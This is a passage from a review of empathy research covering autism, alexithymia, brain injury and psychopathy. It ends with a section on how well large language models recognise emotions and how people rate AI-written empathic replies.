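Observers with more autistic traits were less likely to feel the same emotion as the narrator (40.5% of the time, against 51.4% for those with few autistic traits), whether or not the narrator was autistic. They didn't do better with autistic narrators, as one simple version of the double empathy problem would predict. They also named the emotion correctly less often (58.2% against 68.6%), though that difference wasn't quite significant. The ratio of shared to recognised emotions is 0.70 for observers with more autistic traits and 0.75 for those with few. This measure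 is crude, since people can feel the right emotion without naming it, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference in sharing may again be a difference in recognition.

Coll and colleagues' measure compares observers' feelings with their own judgments of the other person's emotion, so misjudging an unfamiliar face doesn't by itself make sharing look weak. A simple mismatch score, by contrast, will make any two groups that misread each other look unempathic.

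### The dispute over the double empathy problem

Livingston and colleagues (2024) accept that non-autistic people have trouble empathising with autistic people, but argue that the theory of the double empathy problem as a whole has a "precarious theoretical and evidence base". They judge it by what the psychologist Paul Meehl called a derivation chain, in which clear concepts lead to valid measures, which allow predictions that data could refute. In their view, the theory fails at the first step, because its proponents talk loosely of disjuncture and shared understanding instead of defining empathy. They also point to studies in which autistic people had difficulty empathising with each other, and find no causal evidence that mutual misunderstanding harms autistic people's mental health. They worry that therapists and teachers who apply the idea too early could do harm.

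Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that critics hold the hypothesis to a standard that the usual deficit view doesn't meet either. An earlier review by Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research. Researchers also often infer empathy from behaviour such as eye contact, which tends to differ in autistic people whatever they feel, so measuring empathy this way will show a deficit almost by definition. This is a good objection to the deficit view, but it doesn't make the double empathy problem any clearer. Both theories are vague, and both could be wrong.

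Their explanation of why autistic people sometimes misread each other is less convincing. They argue that autistic people grow up among non-autistic people, learn to hide their own ways of expressing themselves, and get little practice at reading one another, so the theory doesn't predict that they will always understand each other. That may be true, but if easy understanding between autistic people supports the theory and difficulty doesn't count against it, the theory risks fitting any result. Its proponents could make it testable again by predicting that autistic people who spend much of their time with other autistic people are better at reading them than those who don't.

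Bollen and van Grunsven doubt that empathy can be quantified at all, and give more weight to autistic people's testimony. They also argue that if the two views are equally uncertain, researchers should prefer the less harmful one, since calling a group unempathic has helped to justify treating its members as less than fully human. This is a strong reason not to claim a deficit on poor evidence, but it can't establish how well autistic and non-autistic people read each other. Testimony about feeling understood also isn't quite the same as evidence of being understood correctly.

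Both sides mostly leave out alexithymia, which might explain part of the misreading. Cheang and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges had more trouble reading the spontaneous expressions of people with alexithymia than those of other people. When the same people posed expressions, the judges read both groups equally accurately. Because alexithymia is so common in autistic people, non-autistic observers could find autistic people hard to read on average even if autism itself had no effect on expression. None of the double empathy experiments described here separated the effects of autism from those of alexithymia. To do so, researchers would have to record several speakers from each of four groups, autistic and non-autistic people with low and high alexithymia. They would then have to show all the recordings to observers chosen in the same way, who would rate both the speaker's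 feelings and their own.

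## Brain injury and psychopathy

Autistic people and people with high alexithymia differ from others in several traits at once, so it is hard to say which trait affects empathy. Brain injury is closer to an experiment, because the person's empathy was presumably ordinary before the stroke or blow to the head, and a later deficit probably comes from the damage. Psychopathy does not allow this before-and-after comparison, but it is the usual example of a condition in which people know what others feel without sharing it.

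### Double dissociation

Suppose that patients with damage to one part of the brain do badly on a test of sharing emotions but normally on a test of theory of mind. The two abilities might depend on separate systems, or the sharing test might simply be harder, so that almost any injury would lower the score. To rule out the second explanation, researchers look for patients with damage elsewhere who show the opposite pattern. If the sharing test were just harder, both groups should do worse on it. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite results a double dissociation.

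A patient who has lost one ability but kept the other shows that people can have the second without the first. A correlation in healthy people is weaker evidence because it can't show this. Two abilities may also look unrelated because the tests are imprecise, or closely related because verbal skill raises both scores.

Even a convincing double dissociation shows only that each of two abilities can be impaired without the other. The two may still work together in ordinary life. Zaki et al. (2011) argue that researchers have relied on tasks designed to isolate the systems for empathy, and so have exaggerated how separate those systems are. In newer research, the systems were often active together and influenced each other.

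### Damage to the frontal lobes

*Two systems for empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, 2009) reports the best-known double dissociation in this field. The study tested whether understanding other people depends on emotional contagion or is independent of it. Dependence is plausible because babies catch other people's distress long before they can take another person's perspective. If understanding does depend on contagion, patients who no longer catch emotions should also have trouble understanding people. If the two are independent, an injury could remove either one alone.

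Eleven patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Eight had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe. The researchers compared them with 11 patients whose damage was outside the frontal lobes and with 34 healthy people. Everyone filled in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index and took two tests. In the emotion test, they saw 52 photographs of eyes and chose one of two words for each. The theory-of-mind test had eight stories in which one person puts an object away and a second person moves it, not knowing that the first is secretly watching. Participants had to work out what the second person thinks the first believes.

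Patients with ventromedial damage did worse on the stories, and those with inferior frontal damage did worse on the photographs. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues combined the tests and questionnaire scales into a cognitive score and an emotional score for each person. Calculated from the reported statistics, the two groups of frontal patients differed by about 1.8 standard deviations in the difference between these scores. This effect is very large, but probably an overestimate with only 19 patients.

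The questionnaire half of the result has a more serious problem. These are the average scores, on scales from −14 to +14:

| Scale | Ventromedial | Inferior frontal | Outside frontal lobes | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | −2.50 | 5.62 | 2.60 | 5.10 |
| Fantasy | −3.88 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Empathic concern | 2.88 | 6.32 | 3.20 | 6.00 |
| Personal distress | 2.38 | 0.09 | −5.40 | −0.50 |
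| Mean of concern and distress | 2.63 | 3.21 | −1.10 | 2.75 |

The last row, calculated from the two above it, is the study's questionnaire measure of emotional empathy. According to the paper's text, patients with inferior frontal damage scored significantly lower on it than healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere, but in the published averages they scored higher than both. Nothing in the paper shows whether the error is in the text or the averages.

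Even if the text is right, the questionnaire provides little evidence about affect sharing. The groups didn't differ significantly in concern (P = 0.08), so the claimed deficit was mainly in personal distress, the only emotional scale that did differ significantly. That scale measures anxiety in tense situations, so a patient who had become calmer in emergencies would score lower even if they shared a friend's sadness as much as before. The patients also described themselves, and brain injury can reduce insight into one's own behaviour.

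The photographs and stories don't depend on self-description, so they are better evidence. But they separate emotion recognition from theory of mind, as Oakley and colleagues did with autism and alexithymia, and don't separate recognising an emotion from sharing it. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues assign recognition and sharing to the same emotional system, and Shamay-Tsoory again groups emotion recognition with emotional contagion in *The Neural Bases for Empathy* (2012). Across all participants, people who reported more distress recognised emotions slightly better (r = 0.29), while concern was unrelated to recognition (r = 0.02).

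This fits Bird and Cook's view that people use the same emotional processes to recognise feelings and to share them. But if a person can lose emotional contagion and keep theory of mind, they could still work out from the situation that a friend is sad.

The anatomical claims are less secure. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues concluded that Brodmann area 44, a part of the inferior frontal gyrus, is critical for emotional empathy. Damage there was more common among the six patients with the lowest emotional scores (P = 0.008). But the researchers compared 24 brain areas and don't report correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction would have lowered the significance threshold to about 0.002. Only four of the eight patients with inferior frontal damage were among the six lowest scorers. About two thirds of all the patients had head injuries, which can cause damage that scans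 miss.

Ventromedial damage doesn't reliably spare emotional empathy either. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy*, review other studies in which such patients often misread facial expressions, particularly fear and disgust. The patients also showed less bodily arousal when they saw pictures of people in pain. The two frontal groups may therefore be less clearly separated than the 2009 results suggest.

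### Damage to the insula

Brain scans can show that the anterior insula is active when people witness pain, but not whether they need it to respond. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*, tested this with patients who had had part of it removed in tumour surgery. These patients were slower and less accurate than others at judging pain in photographs. They also showed a deficit on an implicit test, in which they had to judge something other than pain. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate, the other region that scans most often link with empathy for pain, did not have these problems.

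"Necessary" is a strong word in the title of such a small study. Only three patients had anterior insula damage, while nine had damage elsewhere and 14 had no damage, according to Mount Sinai's press release *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy*. One unusual patient among the three could change the result considerably. The release makes an even stronger claim than the paper's title, calling the anterior insula the centre of human empathy.

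*Multidimensional assessment of empathic abilities in patients with insular glioma* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2016) compared a larger sample of 17 people with a tumour in the insula, 17 with a tumour further back in the brain and 30 healthy people. Participants named the emotions on faces, judged whether a hand or foot was in a painful situation, and used the rest of a scene to work out the emotion of someone whose face was masked.

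| | Insula tumour | Tumour elsewhere | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions named correctly | 72% | 91% | 95% |
| Pain judged correctly | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Masked emotions worked out correctly | 79% | 85% | 88% |
| Empathic concern | 11.1 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Perspective-taking | 8.8 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| TAS-20 | 53.3 | 42.9 | 42.3 |

The patients with insula tumours did worse on every measure in the table. Chen and colleagues concluded that the insula is important for both affective and cognitive empathy, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that the two are separate systems. Some of the tumours had spread into neighbouring tissue, though, so damage to the insula may not explain all the deficits.

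The most interesting result is that alexithymia scores were about 11 points higher in the insula group (this is from the paper's table; the text describes them as lower). This supports the idea that damage to a region involved in sensing the body can make people less able to identify their feelings. But the average was still well below the usual cut-off of 61, and the researchers didn't test the patients before their tumours developed.

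Neither study shows that insula damage reduces affect sharing. A person can judge that a knife is cutting a finger, and that this hurts, without feeling anything. All three of Chen and colleagues' tasks measure recognition, including the one they classify as cognitive. On the questionnaire, the insula patients reported less concern than the others but about as much personal distress. Testing whether sharing is also reduced would require a measure like the one Coll and colleagues proposed.

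One patient's case raises doubts about the insula's role even in a person's own pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who still found pain emotionally unpleasant despite extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain. The paper also discusses six stroke patients with insula damage who could feel pain but weren't distressed by it. Their damage often extended into neighbouring areas, however, and no later study had replicated the finding. If a person can find pain distressing with very little insula left, the systems that the shared-network model relies on must extend well beyond it.

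### Psychopathy compared with autism

Psychopathy is a disorder involving callousness, shallow emotion, lack of guilt, impulsivity and antisocial behaviour, according to the review *The anatomy of empathy*. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* estimates that about 1% of the general population has high levels of these traits. In children, researchers study the related callous-unemotional traits, which include indifference to others and lack of remorse.

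Many researchers describe psychopathy and autism as opposites. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, summarises the view that autistic people have difficulty with cognitive but not affective empathy, while people with psychopathy show the reverse pattern. If this is right, the two conditions form another double dissociation, one that does not involve brain injury.

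Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, compared boys who had psychopathic tendencies with autistic boys. They also included boys who had conduct problems but no psychopathic tendencies, to check whether bad behaviour in general goes with low empathy. The boys with psychopathic tendencies had trouble with feeling and caring, while the autistic boys had trouble knowing what others think.

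In *Dissecting empathy*, Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013) found a similar split in a community sample of 110 adults. Those with more psychopathic traits resonated less with other people's emotions, and those with more autistic traits had more trouble taking other people's perspectives. Alexithymia was also associated with less resonance, independently of psychopathic traits. This supports the part of the alexithymia hypothesis about sharing emotions, and suggests that people can share little of what others feel for at least two reasons.

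It is harder to show that psychopathic traits don't go with worse perspective-taking, or autistic traits with less resonance. A study of 110 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.26 and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one, so it could miss a slight relation of either kind.

The term "cognitive empathy" also obscures a difference between theory of mind and emotion recognition in psychopathy. The systematic review reports that people with psychopathy have intact theory of mind but difficulty recognising emotions, especially fear and sadness, which would normally warn someone that they are hurting another person. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* also lists difficulty with emotional expressions among the problems that psychopathy and autism share. As with the frontal lobe patients, recognising emotions from faces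 seems more closely linked to sharing them than to theory of mind. People with psychopathy may therefore understand very well that a threat will frighten someone but still be slow to notice fear on that person's face, contrary to the familiar picture of the psychopath who reads everyone's feelings perfectly.

In psychopathy, even theory of mind may be normal only when people are asked to use it. *Rational, emotional, or both* distinguishes tasks that explicitly ask people to take another's perspective from tasks that don't. People with high psychopathic traits do as well as others on the explicit tasks but considerably worse on the rest. Experimenters usually prompt people to take another's perspective, but someone about to take advantage of a friend has to consider the friend's point of view unprompted.

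### Inability or lack of inclination

A brain-imaging experiment by Meffert and colleagues (2013) suggests that the same is true of sharing. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, the researchers scanned adults with psychopathy and controls. Participants first simply watched clips of someone's hand getting hurt. They were also told to imagine what the person was feeling as they watched, and they experienced the same treatment on their own hands. The researchers then looked for brain activity that occurred both when participants felt pain and when they saw it.

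When people with psychopathy simply watched, this overlap was weaker than in controls. When they were asked to imagine the other person's feelings, it was similar to that of controls. They therefore seem to have at least some capacity to respond to another person's pain, but a weaker tendency to use it.

The evidence is indirect. Overlapping brain activity is no more reliable a sign of shared feeling here than it is in the insula, and people who imagine pain because a researcher told them to may not be moved by it. Actors can vividly imagine a character's grief without caring about anyone. People with psychopathy might also respond weakly during passive watching because they find other people's pain uninteresting, pay attention to something else in the clip, or avoid the feeling to keep it from getting in the way of what they want.

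Attention may not be enough to strengthen the insula response in people with alexithymia. The men in the 2010 shock experiment had reason to attend to their own feelings, yet those with more alexithymia still had a weaker response. But they weren't told to imagine what their partner felt, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. Repeating Meffert and colleagues' experiment with people who have alexithymia would show whether the instruction helps them too.

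Scheffer and colleagues measured the inclination to empathise in 13 patients with ventromedial damage, which sometimes changes personality in ways that resemble psychopathy. On each of 40 trials, participants chose between two decks of cards before seeing a photograph of a child refugee. Depending on the deck, they were told to focus on the child's feelings or to describe the child's appearance. The patients chose the feelings deck 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with damage elsewhere and 37% for healthy people. The 95% interval for the difference between the ventromedial patients and healthy people runs from about 8 percentage points lower for the patients to 28 points higher, so the patients were probably not much less willing to empathise.

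If so, ventromedial damage differs from psychopathy because the patients may try to empathise but do it poorly. Scheffer and colleagues didn't test how well these particular patients could empathise, though. They also point out that such patients often do well in structured laboratory tasks but behave quite differently outside them. In one study they describe, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game in which they divided money with a partner. Most people gave more to a partner they thought was suffering, but patients with ventromedial damage did not.

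### Alexithymia in moral dilemmas

Researchers have studied the moral side of alexithymia mostly with hypothetical dilemmas. In a typical one, a person can save five people only by personally killing someone else. Psychologists call approval of the killing a utilitarian judgment. Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, describe two ways to reach it. A person may feel little concern for the victim, or may feel horror at the killing but overrule it because five lives outweigh one.

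They found that people with more alexithymia were more likely to make the utilitarian judgment, and that lower empathic concern accounted for the link. In *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013) had already found lower empathic concern among people who made such judgments, but they did not look at alexithymia.

In autistic people, alexithymia and autism appear to influence these judgments in opposite directions. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* links alexithymic traits with lower concern and more approval of the killing, and autistic traits with higher personal distress and less approval. These effects could cancel out, so an autistic group could give ordinary answers on average even though both traits affect its members. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in students, where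 distress and concern related differently to the two traits.

These results are about care for a victim, and they don't show that people with alexithymia share less of the victim's feelings. Questionnaires that measure concern have the same weakness as those that measure sharing. Someone with alexithymia who donates every month and visits a sick neighbour might still disagree with the statement "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me". Some of the link between alexithymia and low concern could therefore come from the wording.

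The utilitarian judgment is also not a good measure of callousness. The five people in the dilemma will die if nobody acts, so a person who cares about them has a reason to approve of the killing. Someone indifferent to everyone might give the same answer. People's answers about an imaginary killing may also have little to do with how they treat an upset colleague.

### Low sharing and low concern

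Studies of brain injury and psychopathy often treat sharing an emotion and feeling concern as one thing. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues averaged concern scores with distress scores, as did Chen and colleagues, but neither scale measures whether a person comes to feel what someone else feels. The diagnosis of psychopathy itself involves callousness, which is close to a lack of concern, so it is unsurprising that people with psychopathy show little concern. They also share fewer emotions, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other.

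*Facial responsiveness of psychopaths* describes the view that people must simulate another's emotion internally before they can feel concern, and there is a reasonable argument for it. A child who hits a friend and catches some of the friend's distress has an immediate reason to stop, and may learn to avoid causing such distress. If this never happens, concern might not develop normally. But an adult could have learned to care in other ways, and might go on caring about people whose feelings they no longer share. *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality in People Who Are Diagnosed* points out that autistic people act morally, although researchers still disagree about whether they lack empathy.

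If alexithymia reduces emotional sharing, low sharing does not seem to be enough to produce psychopathic conduct, because most people with alexithymia are not psychopaths. Estimates of alexithymia in the general population run from about 5% to 12%, while about 1% of people have high psychopathic traits. Even if everyone in that 1% also had alexithymia, they would make up only between a twelfth and a fifth of people with alexithymia. In Wang and colleagues' study, students with more alexithymia also reported only slightly less concern.

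## How well AI systems recognise emotions and respond to them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from huge amounts of text. They can take many of the tests that psychologists give to people. If they recognise emotions well but share none of them, they are a clearer example than psychopathy of recognition without sharing. Researchers have measured quite thoroughly how well the models recognise emotions and how people react to their replies, but have hardly begun to measure whether the models share emotions.

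### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five written tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

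| Test | Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Name the emotion that fits a situation | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name two emotions that someone feels together or in turn | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose thoughts about one's own upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to deal with someone else's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

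Of the five tests, only the STEU and GEMOK-Blends require identifying what someone feels. The models led by 18 points on each of these, and by 26 to 30 points on the other three, which are about handling emotions.

The models' lead over people on GECo Regulation probably exaggerates the difference in knowledge. People had to choose which two of four thoughts they would have if, say, their boss ignored a success. Those who admit they would think the boss is always unfair lose credit, even if they know the thought is unhelpful. A model has no boss, and Schlegel and colleagues say it was told to choose the correct option. People scored 56%, while two random choices would earn 50% on average, so their score may reflect how they react more than what they know.

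The models' lead also depends on the comparison group. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) compared models with 118 psychology students in Sydney who averaged 71% on the STEU, 11 points above the people in the table. GPT-4o scored 80%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet (73%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (71%) did about as well as the students. Some small models did far worse. Falcon-7B scored 15%, below the roughly 20% expected from guessing among five options.

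Models may have seen some of the test questions during training, a possibility that Schlegel and colleagues don't discuss in their main text. All the items in the STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends are available online. However, the GECo Regulation items are protected by copyright, and the models' lead on that test was among the largest. If memorised answers explained most of the models' lead, it should have been smaller there. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because copyrighted text can also end up in training data and the human score on that test was low for other reasons.

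The second half of the study is better evidence against pure memorisation. Researchers gave ChatGPT-4 the original questions and the correct answers to those it had got wrong, then had it write 105 new questions with answers. Raters found 88% of the new scenarios not very similar to any original. Across five further studies, 467 people chose ChatGPT's intended answer 63% of the time, compared with 62% for the original tests. So ChatGPT could apply information about emotions to new situations, but results varied widely between tests. People got 93% on its version of the STEM, which was too easy, and only 47% on its version of GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68% on the original. Where most people disagree with ChatGPT's answer, that answer may be wrong.

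The models may not reach their answers the way people do. Their results agreed closely with one another across items (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation between the models' and people's success on each item was only 0.46. Test developers often define the correct answer from a psychological theory, and a model trained on textbooks might know that theory better than a student does.

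The models in both papers date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor estimate of what current models can do. Schlegel and colleagues think it is hard to predict how later versions will perform. Changes in design or training data could make the results worse, but newer models had outperformed older ones on theory-of-mind tasks and might do the same on emotional intelligence tests.

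### Eyes, near-synonyms and missed emotions

Written scenarios contain most of the information needed to work out an emotion. Williams and Rosman also gave three models a harder test, Seeing Emotions in the Eyes, which has 48 pictures covering six emotions. They compared the models with 200 master's students in Milan.

| | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Happiness | Sadness | Surprise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
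| GPT-4o | 63% | 88% | 50% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 13% | 56% | 6% | 75% | 50% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 25% | 44% | 38% | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Students | 66% | 63% | 67% | 70% | 69% | 69% | 67% |

GPT-4o scored higher than the students on average, but not on anger or fear. Gemini and Claude did much worse than they had on the written test, and Gemini almost never recognised happiness from the eyes. The paper's discussion describes both GPT-4o and Gemini as superior on five of the six emotions, but Gemini beat the students only on anger and sadness. So in 2024, good results on written scenarios didn't guarantee good results on eyes. People with alexithymia showed a similar contrast between eyes and film in Oakley and colleagues' experiment. The causes could be entirely different, though, since a model may fail because it processes small images badly.

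Schlegel and colleagues report that automatic recognition of emotions in voices and video has reached human accuracy, but they rely on a 2018 article, which predates these models. They also left out the part of the GECo that tests recognition from nonverbal cues.

Language models are better at identifying broad groups of emotions than specific ones. Zhao, Okawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write 20 scenes for each of 135 emotion words without using the word itself. They asked another model, Llama 405B, to name the emotion. It gave the intended word 15.2% of the time, but when the researchers sorted the words into six broad groups, such as joy and fear, it chose the right group 87.1% of the time.

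Many of the 135 words are close in meaning, so part of the 15.2% reflects the strictness of the test. Answering "joy" for a scene about optimism, for example, is a small mistake. No person checked what the scenes expressed, so some of Llama's errors may be reasonable disagreements with GPT-4o.

More worryingly, Zhao and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy changed when they made it answer as a member of a particular group, with a prompt such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". It was less accurate as a woman than as a man, as a Black person than as a White person, and as a poor person than as a rich one. When answering as a low-income Black man, it often labelled sadness as anger. Because the scenes stayed the same and only the supposed observer changed, these results show that the model associates groups with particular emotions. They don't show that it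 misreads the emotions of Black men, but a chatbot given a user's background could plausibly apply the same stereotype to the user.

In all these tests, the model is told that there is an emotion to find. In conversation it must first detect one, and people often mention their feelings indirectly or not at all. In a later experiment, the researcher asked one participant for a recent emotional experience, and the participant wrote only "Asking about natal charts". The model explained what natal charts are. The researcher excluded eight participants because the model's replies had missed their experience in this way, about 3% of those who remained after other exclusions. Schlegel and colleagues also warn that small changes to a prompt can disrupt a model's performance. They add that most research has used single prompts, whereas a real conversation requires the model to keep track of a person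 over time.

### An empathy questionnaire for language models

Williams and Rosman measured affective empathy separately with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people describe their own reactions to others. They prompted 11 models to answer as if they were evaluating their own emotional experiences. GPT-4o scored highest, at 14, and five models scored 0, while undergraduate psychology students averaged about 44.5. Williams and Rosman attribute the gap to the models' lack of genuine emotional experience.

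The scores of 0 are strange given how the standard questionnaire works. It has 16 statements, which people rate from 0 (never) to 4 (always). Half of them describe a lack of empathy, such as being undisturbed by other people's misfortunes, and the scorer reverses those ratings. A model that answered "never" throughout, which would amount to denying any reaction, would score 8 × 0 + 8 × 4 = 32 out of 64. To score 0, it would have to answer "always" to every statement describing a lack of empathy and "never" to the rest.

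The zeros seem more likely to come from the scoring. The paper's main text describes the score as the sum of the responses. It doesn't mention reverse-scoring any of them or explain what happened when a model refused to answer. If the five models answered "never" every time, standard scoring would reduce the gap between them and the students from about 44 points to about 12.

Even a correct score would be hard to interpret. A statement about sharing a friend's excitement is meant to measure a feeling, but the model's answer depends on its training. A model that has only learned to continue text may describe human feelings, because people wrote most of that text. Developers then fine-tune it with example answers and human ratings. They could train it to say that it is a program without feelings, or to play a warm companion who is always moved by the user's news. The first version would score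 low and the second high, but the scores wouldn't show whether either version feels anything.

GPT-4o scored 14 and Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI developed, scored 0. Different training or instructions could easily produce such a gap, and would explain the results at least as well as real differences in feeling. People with alexithymia may report their feelings inaccurately, but researchers don't know whether a language model has any feelings to report.

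### Third-party ratings of compassion

A reply can express empathy whatever its writer feels, and expression is much easier to study than feeling. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts of five good and five bad experiences. Participants read all ten accounts, or six in the last experiment, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They rated how compassionate each reply was and chose the better one.

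The human writers were probably fairly good. For the first two experiments, graduate students and research assistants chose the five most compassionate of ten online volunteers. For the other two, the writers were five crisis-line volunteers trained in emotional support.

| Experiment | Human writers | Source labels | Lead of AI in compassion (1–5 scale) | Choices for the AI reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
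| 1 | Selected volunteers | Hidden | 0.58 | Above half |
| 2 | Selected volunteers | Hidden | 0.65 | 68% |
| 2 | Selected volunteers | Shown | 0.27 | 57% |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | Hidden | 0.83 | 74% |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | Shown | 0.38 | 62% |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | Shown | 0.50 | Above half |

People preferred the AI replies every time, even when they knew which ones came from AI, though labelling them cut the AI's advantage in compassion by more than half. The advantage was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

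The last experiment examined the reasons in more detail. Participants rated the AI replies higher for understanding (3.23 against 2.99), validating the person's feelings (3.54 against 3.24) and, by the largest margin, caring (3.24 against 2.69). They knew that a program had written these replies, so their ratings of caring were probably based more on the wording than on their beliefs about the writer. The compassion score has the same limitation, because one of its three items is whether the reply reflected the emotional state in the account, which a writer could do without concern for the person.

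The claim that AI outperforms experts needs more caution. Hundreds of people rated the replies, but only five crisis-line volunteers wrote the expert ones, so the result could depend on those five. They were trained for telephone calls, where tone of voice and timing matter, but here they had to write to somebody who might not exist. In a supplementary comparison, their replies were no more compassionate than those of the selected online volunteers. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 writes compassionate messages better than these people do, but it did not test how GPT-4 compares with a trained volunteer on a call.

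The raters were also third parties. A reply that repeats someone's feelings and validates them may read well to a bystander but seem formulaic to the person who is upset. To test this, researchers would need to ask the people receiving the replies.

### The same reply with a human or AI label

Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, collected recipients' own judgements of empathic replies in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they were told came from either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote all the replies, so any average difference in ratings should come from what participants believed about the source.

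Participants who thought a person had written to them rated the reply as more empathic, by a modest 0.34 standard deviations. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who thought a person had written the reply would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Across the studies, participants also felt more positive and fewer negative emotions when the reply was labelled as human. Those who suspected that the human writer had used AI found the reply less empathic and supportive, although nobody had suggested this to them.

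In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, doctoral student Dora Zhao (2025) repeated this first study as a class project with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. She recruited 348 people and analysed 272 after exclusions. The label effect was 0.47 standard deviations. A sample of this size gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the replication confirms the effect but doesn't show that it has grown.

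In Zhao's replication, the label made a larger difference to how much participants thought the writer shared their feelings and cared than to how well they thought the writer understood them, where the difference was not statistically significant. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that replies emphasising emotional sharing and care accounted for most of the label effect. People seem more willing to believe that an AI understands them than that it shares their feelings. Since an AI wrote the replies in both groups, the ratings of sharing mostly reflect what people already believe about humans and machines, and can't be used to judge whether the writer shared any feelings.

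Good wording raises ratings, while an AI label lowers them. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* separated these effects by showing participants answers written by ChatGPT or by physicians on an online forum and telling them, truthfully or not, who had written each one. Participants rated ChatGPT's answers higher than physicians' regardless of who they thought had written them. They also rated answers higher when they believed a physician had written them. Both effects were large and additive, so ChatGPT's answers received the highest ratings when participants attributed them to a physician.

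In another experiment, which Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, AI replies made recipients feel more heard than human replies did, but believing that a reply came from an AI reduced this feeling. When the labels were accurate, recipients felt equally heard by both, so a service that tells its users the truth can't combine the advantage of AI-written replies with the advantage of seeming human. This is less favourable to AI than the third-party ratings, in which the labelled AI replies still scored higher. However, the human replies recipients received came from ordinary people, and none of these experiments compared recipients and third parties on the same replies.

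### Choosing a listener and longer use

Experiments usually assign people to receive empathy from a human or an AI, but in ordinary life people choose. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, published in January 2026, let participants choose, and they tended to pick a human even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. A preprint that appears to describe the same work, *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, reports four studies with 691 people. According to the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, people can prefer a human even when they have to wait for the reply.

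People's ratings and choices can differ without contradiction, because a rating concerns the message, while a choice may also depend on wanting a particular kind of listener. But choosing a listener in an experiment takes little effort, whereas someone who is lonely at two in the morning may have nobody to ask. That person could use a chatbot every night and still prefer a friend.

These papers contain less evidence about longer contact. In one experiment that Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, people who disclosed their emotions during a 25-minute conversation benefited whether they thought they were talking to a person or an AI. Perhaps much of the benefit came from putting the experience into words, which would help even if the listener contributed little.

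Results from actual use are less encouraging. In an earlier survey, Zhao and her colleagues found that people who interacted with AI companions on Character.AI tended to have lower well-being. She points out that these data are only correlational. Unhappy people may turn to companions more often, or the companions may take the place of friends, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. A trial that randomly assigned people to use a companion for several months could tell them apart, especially if it also recorded how much time people spent with others.

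### Measuring whether a model shares a feeling

Measuring affect sharing as Coll and colleagues proposed requires data on both the observer's own feeling and the observer's judgment of the other person. Written tests of models measure only the judgment. Compassion ratings assess the reply, and studies of recipients assess the person who reads it, so none of these methods measures the observer's own feeling.

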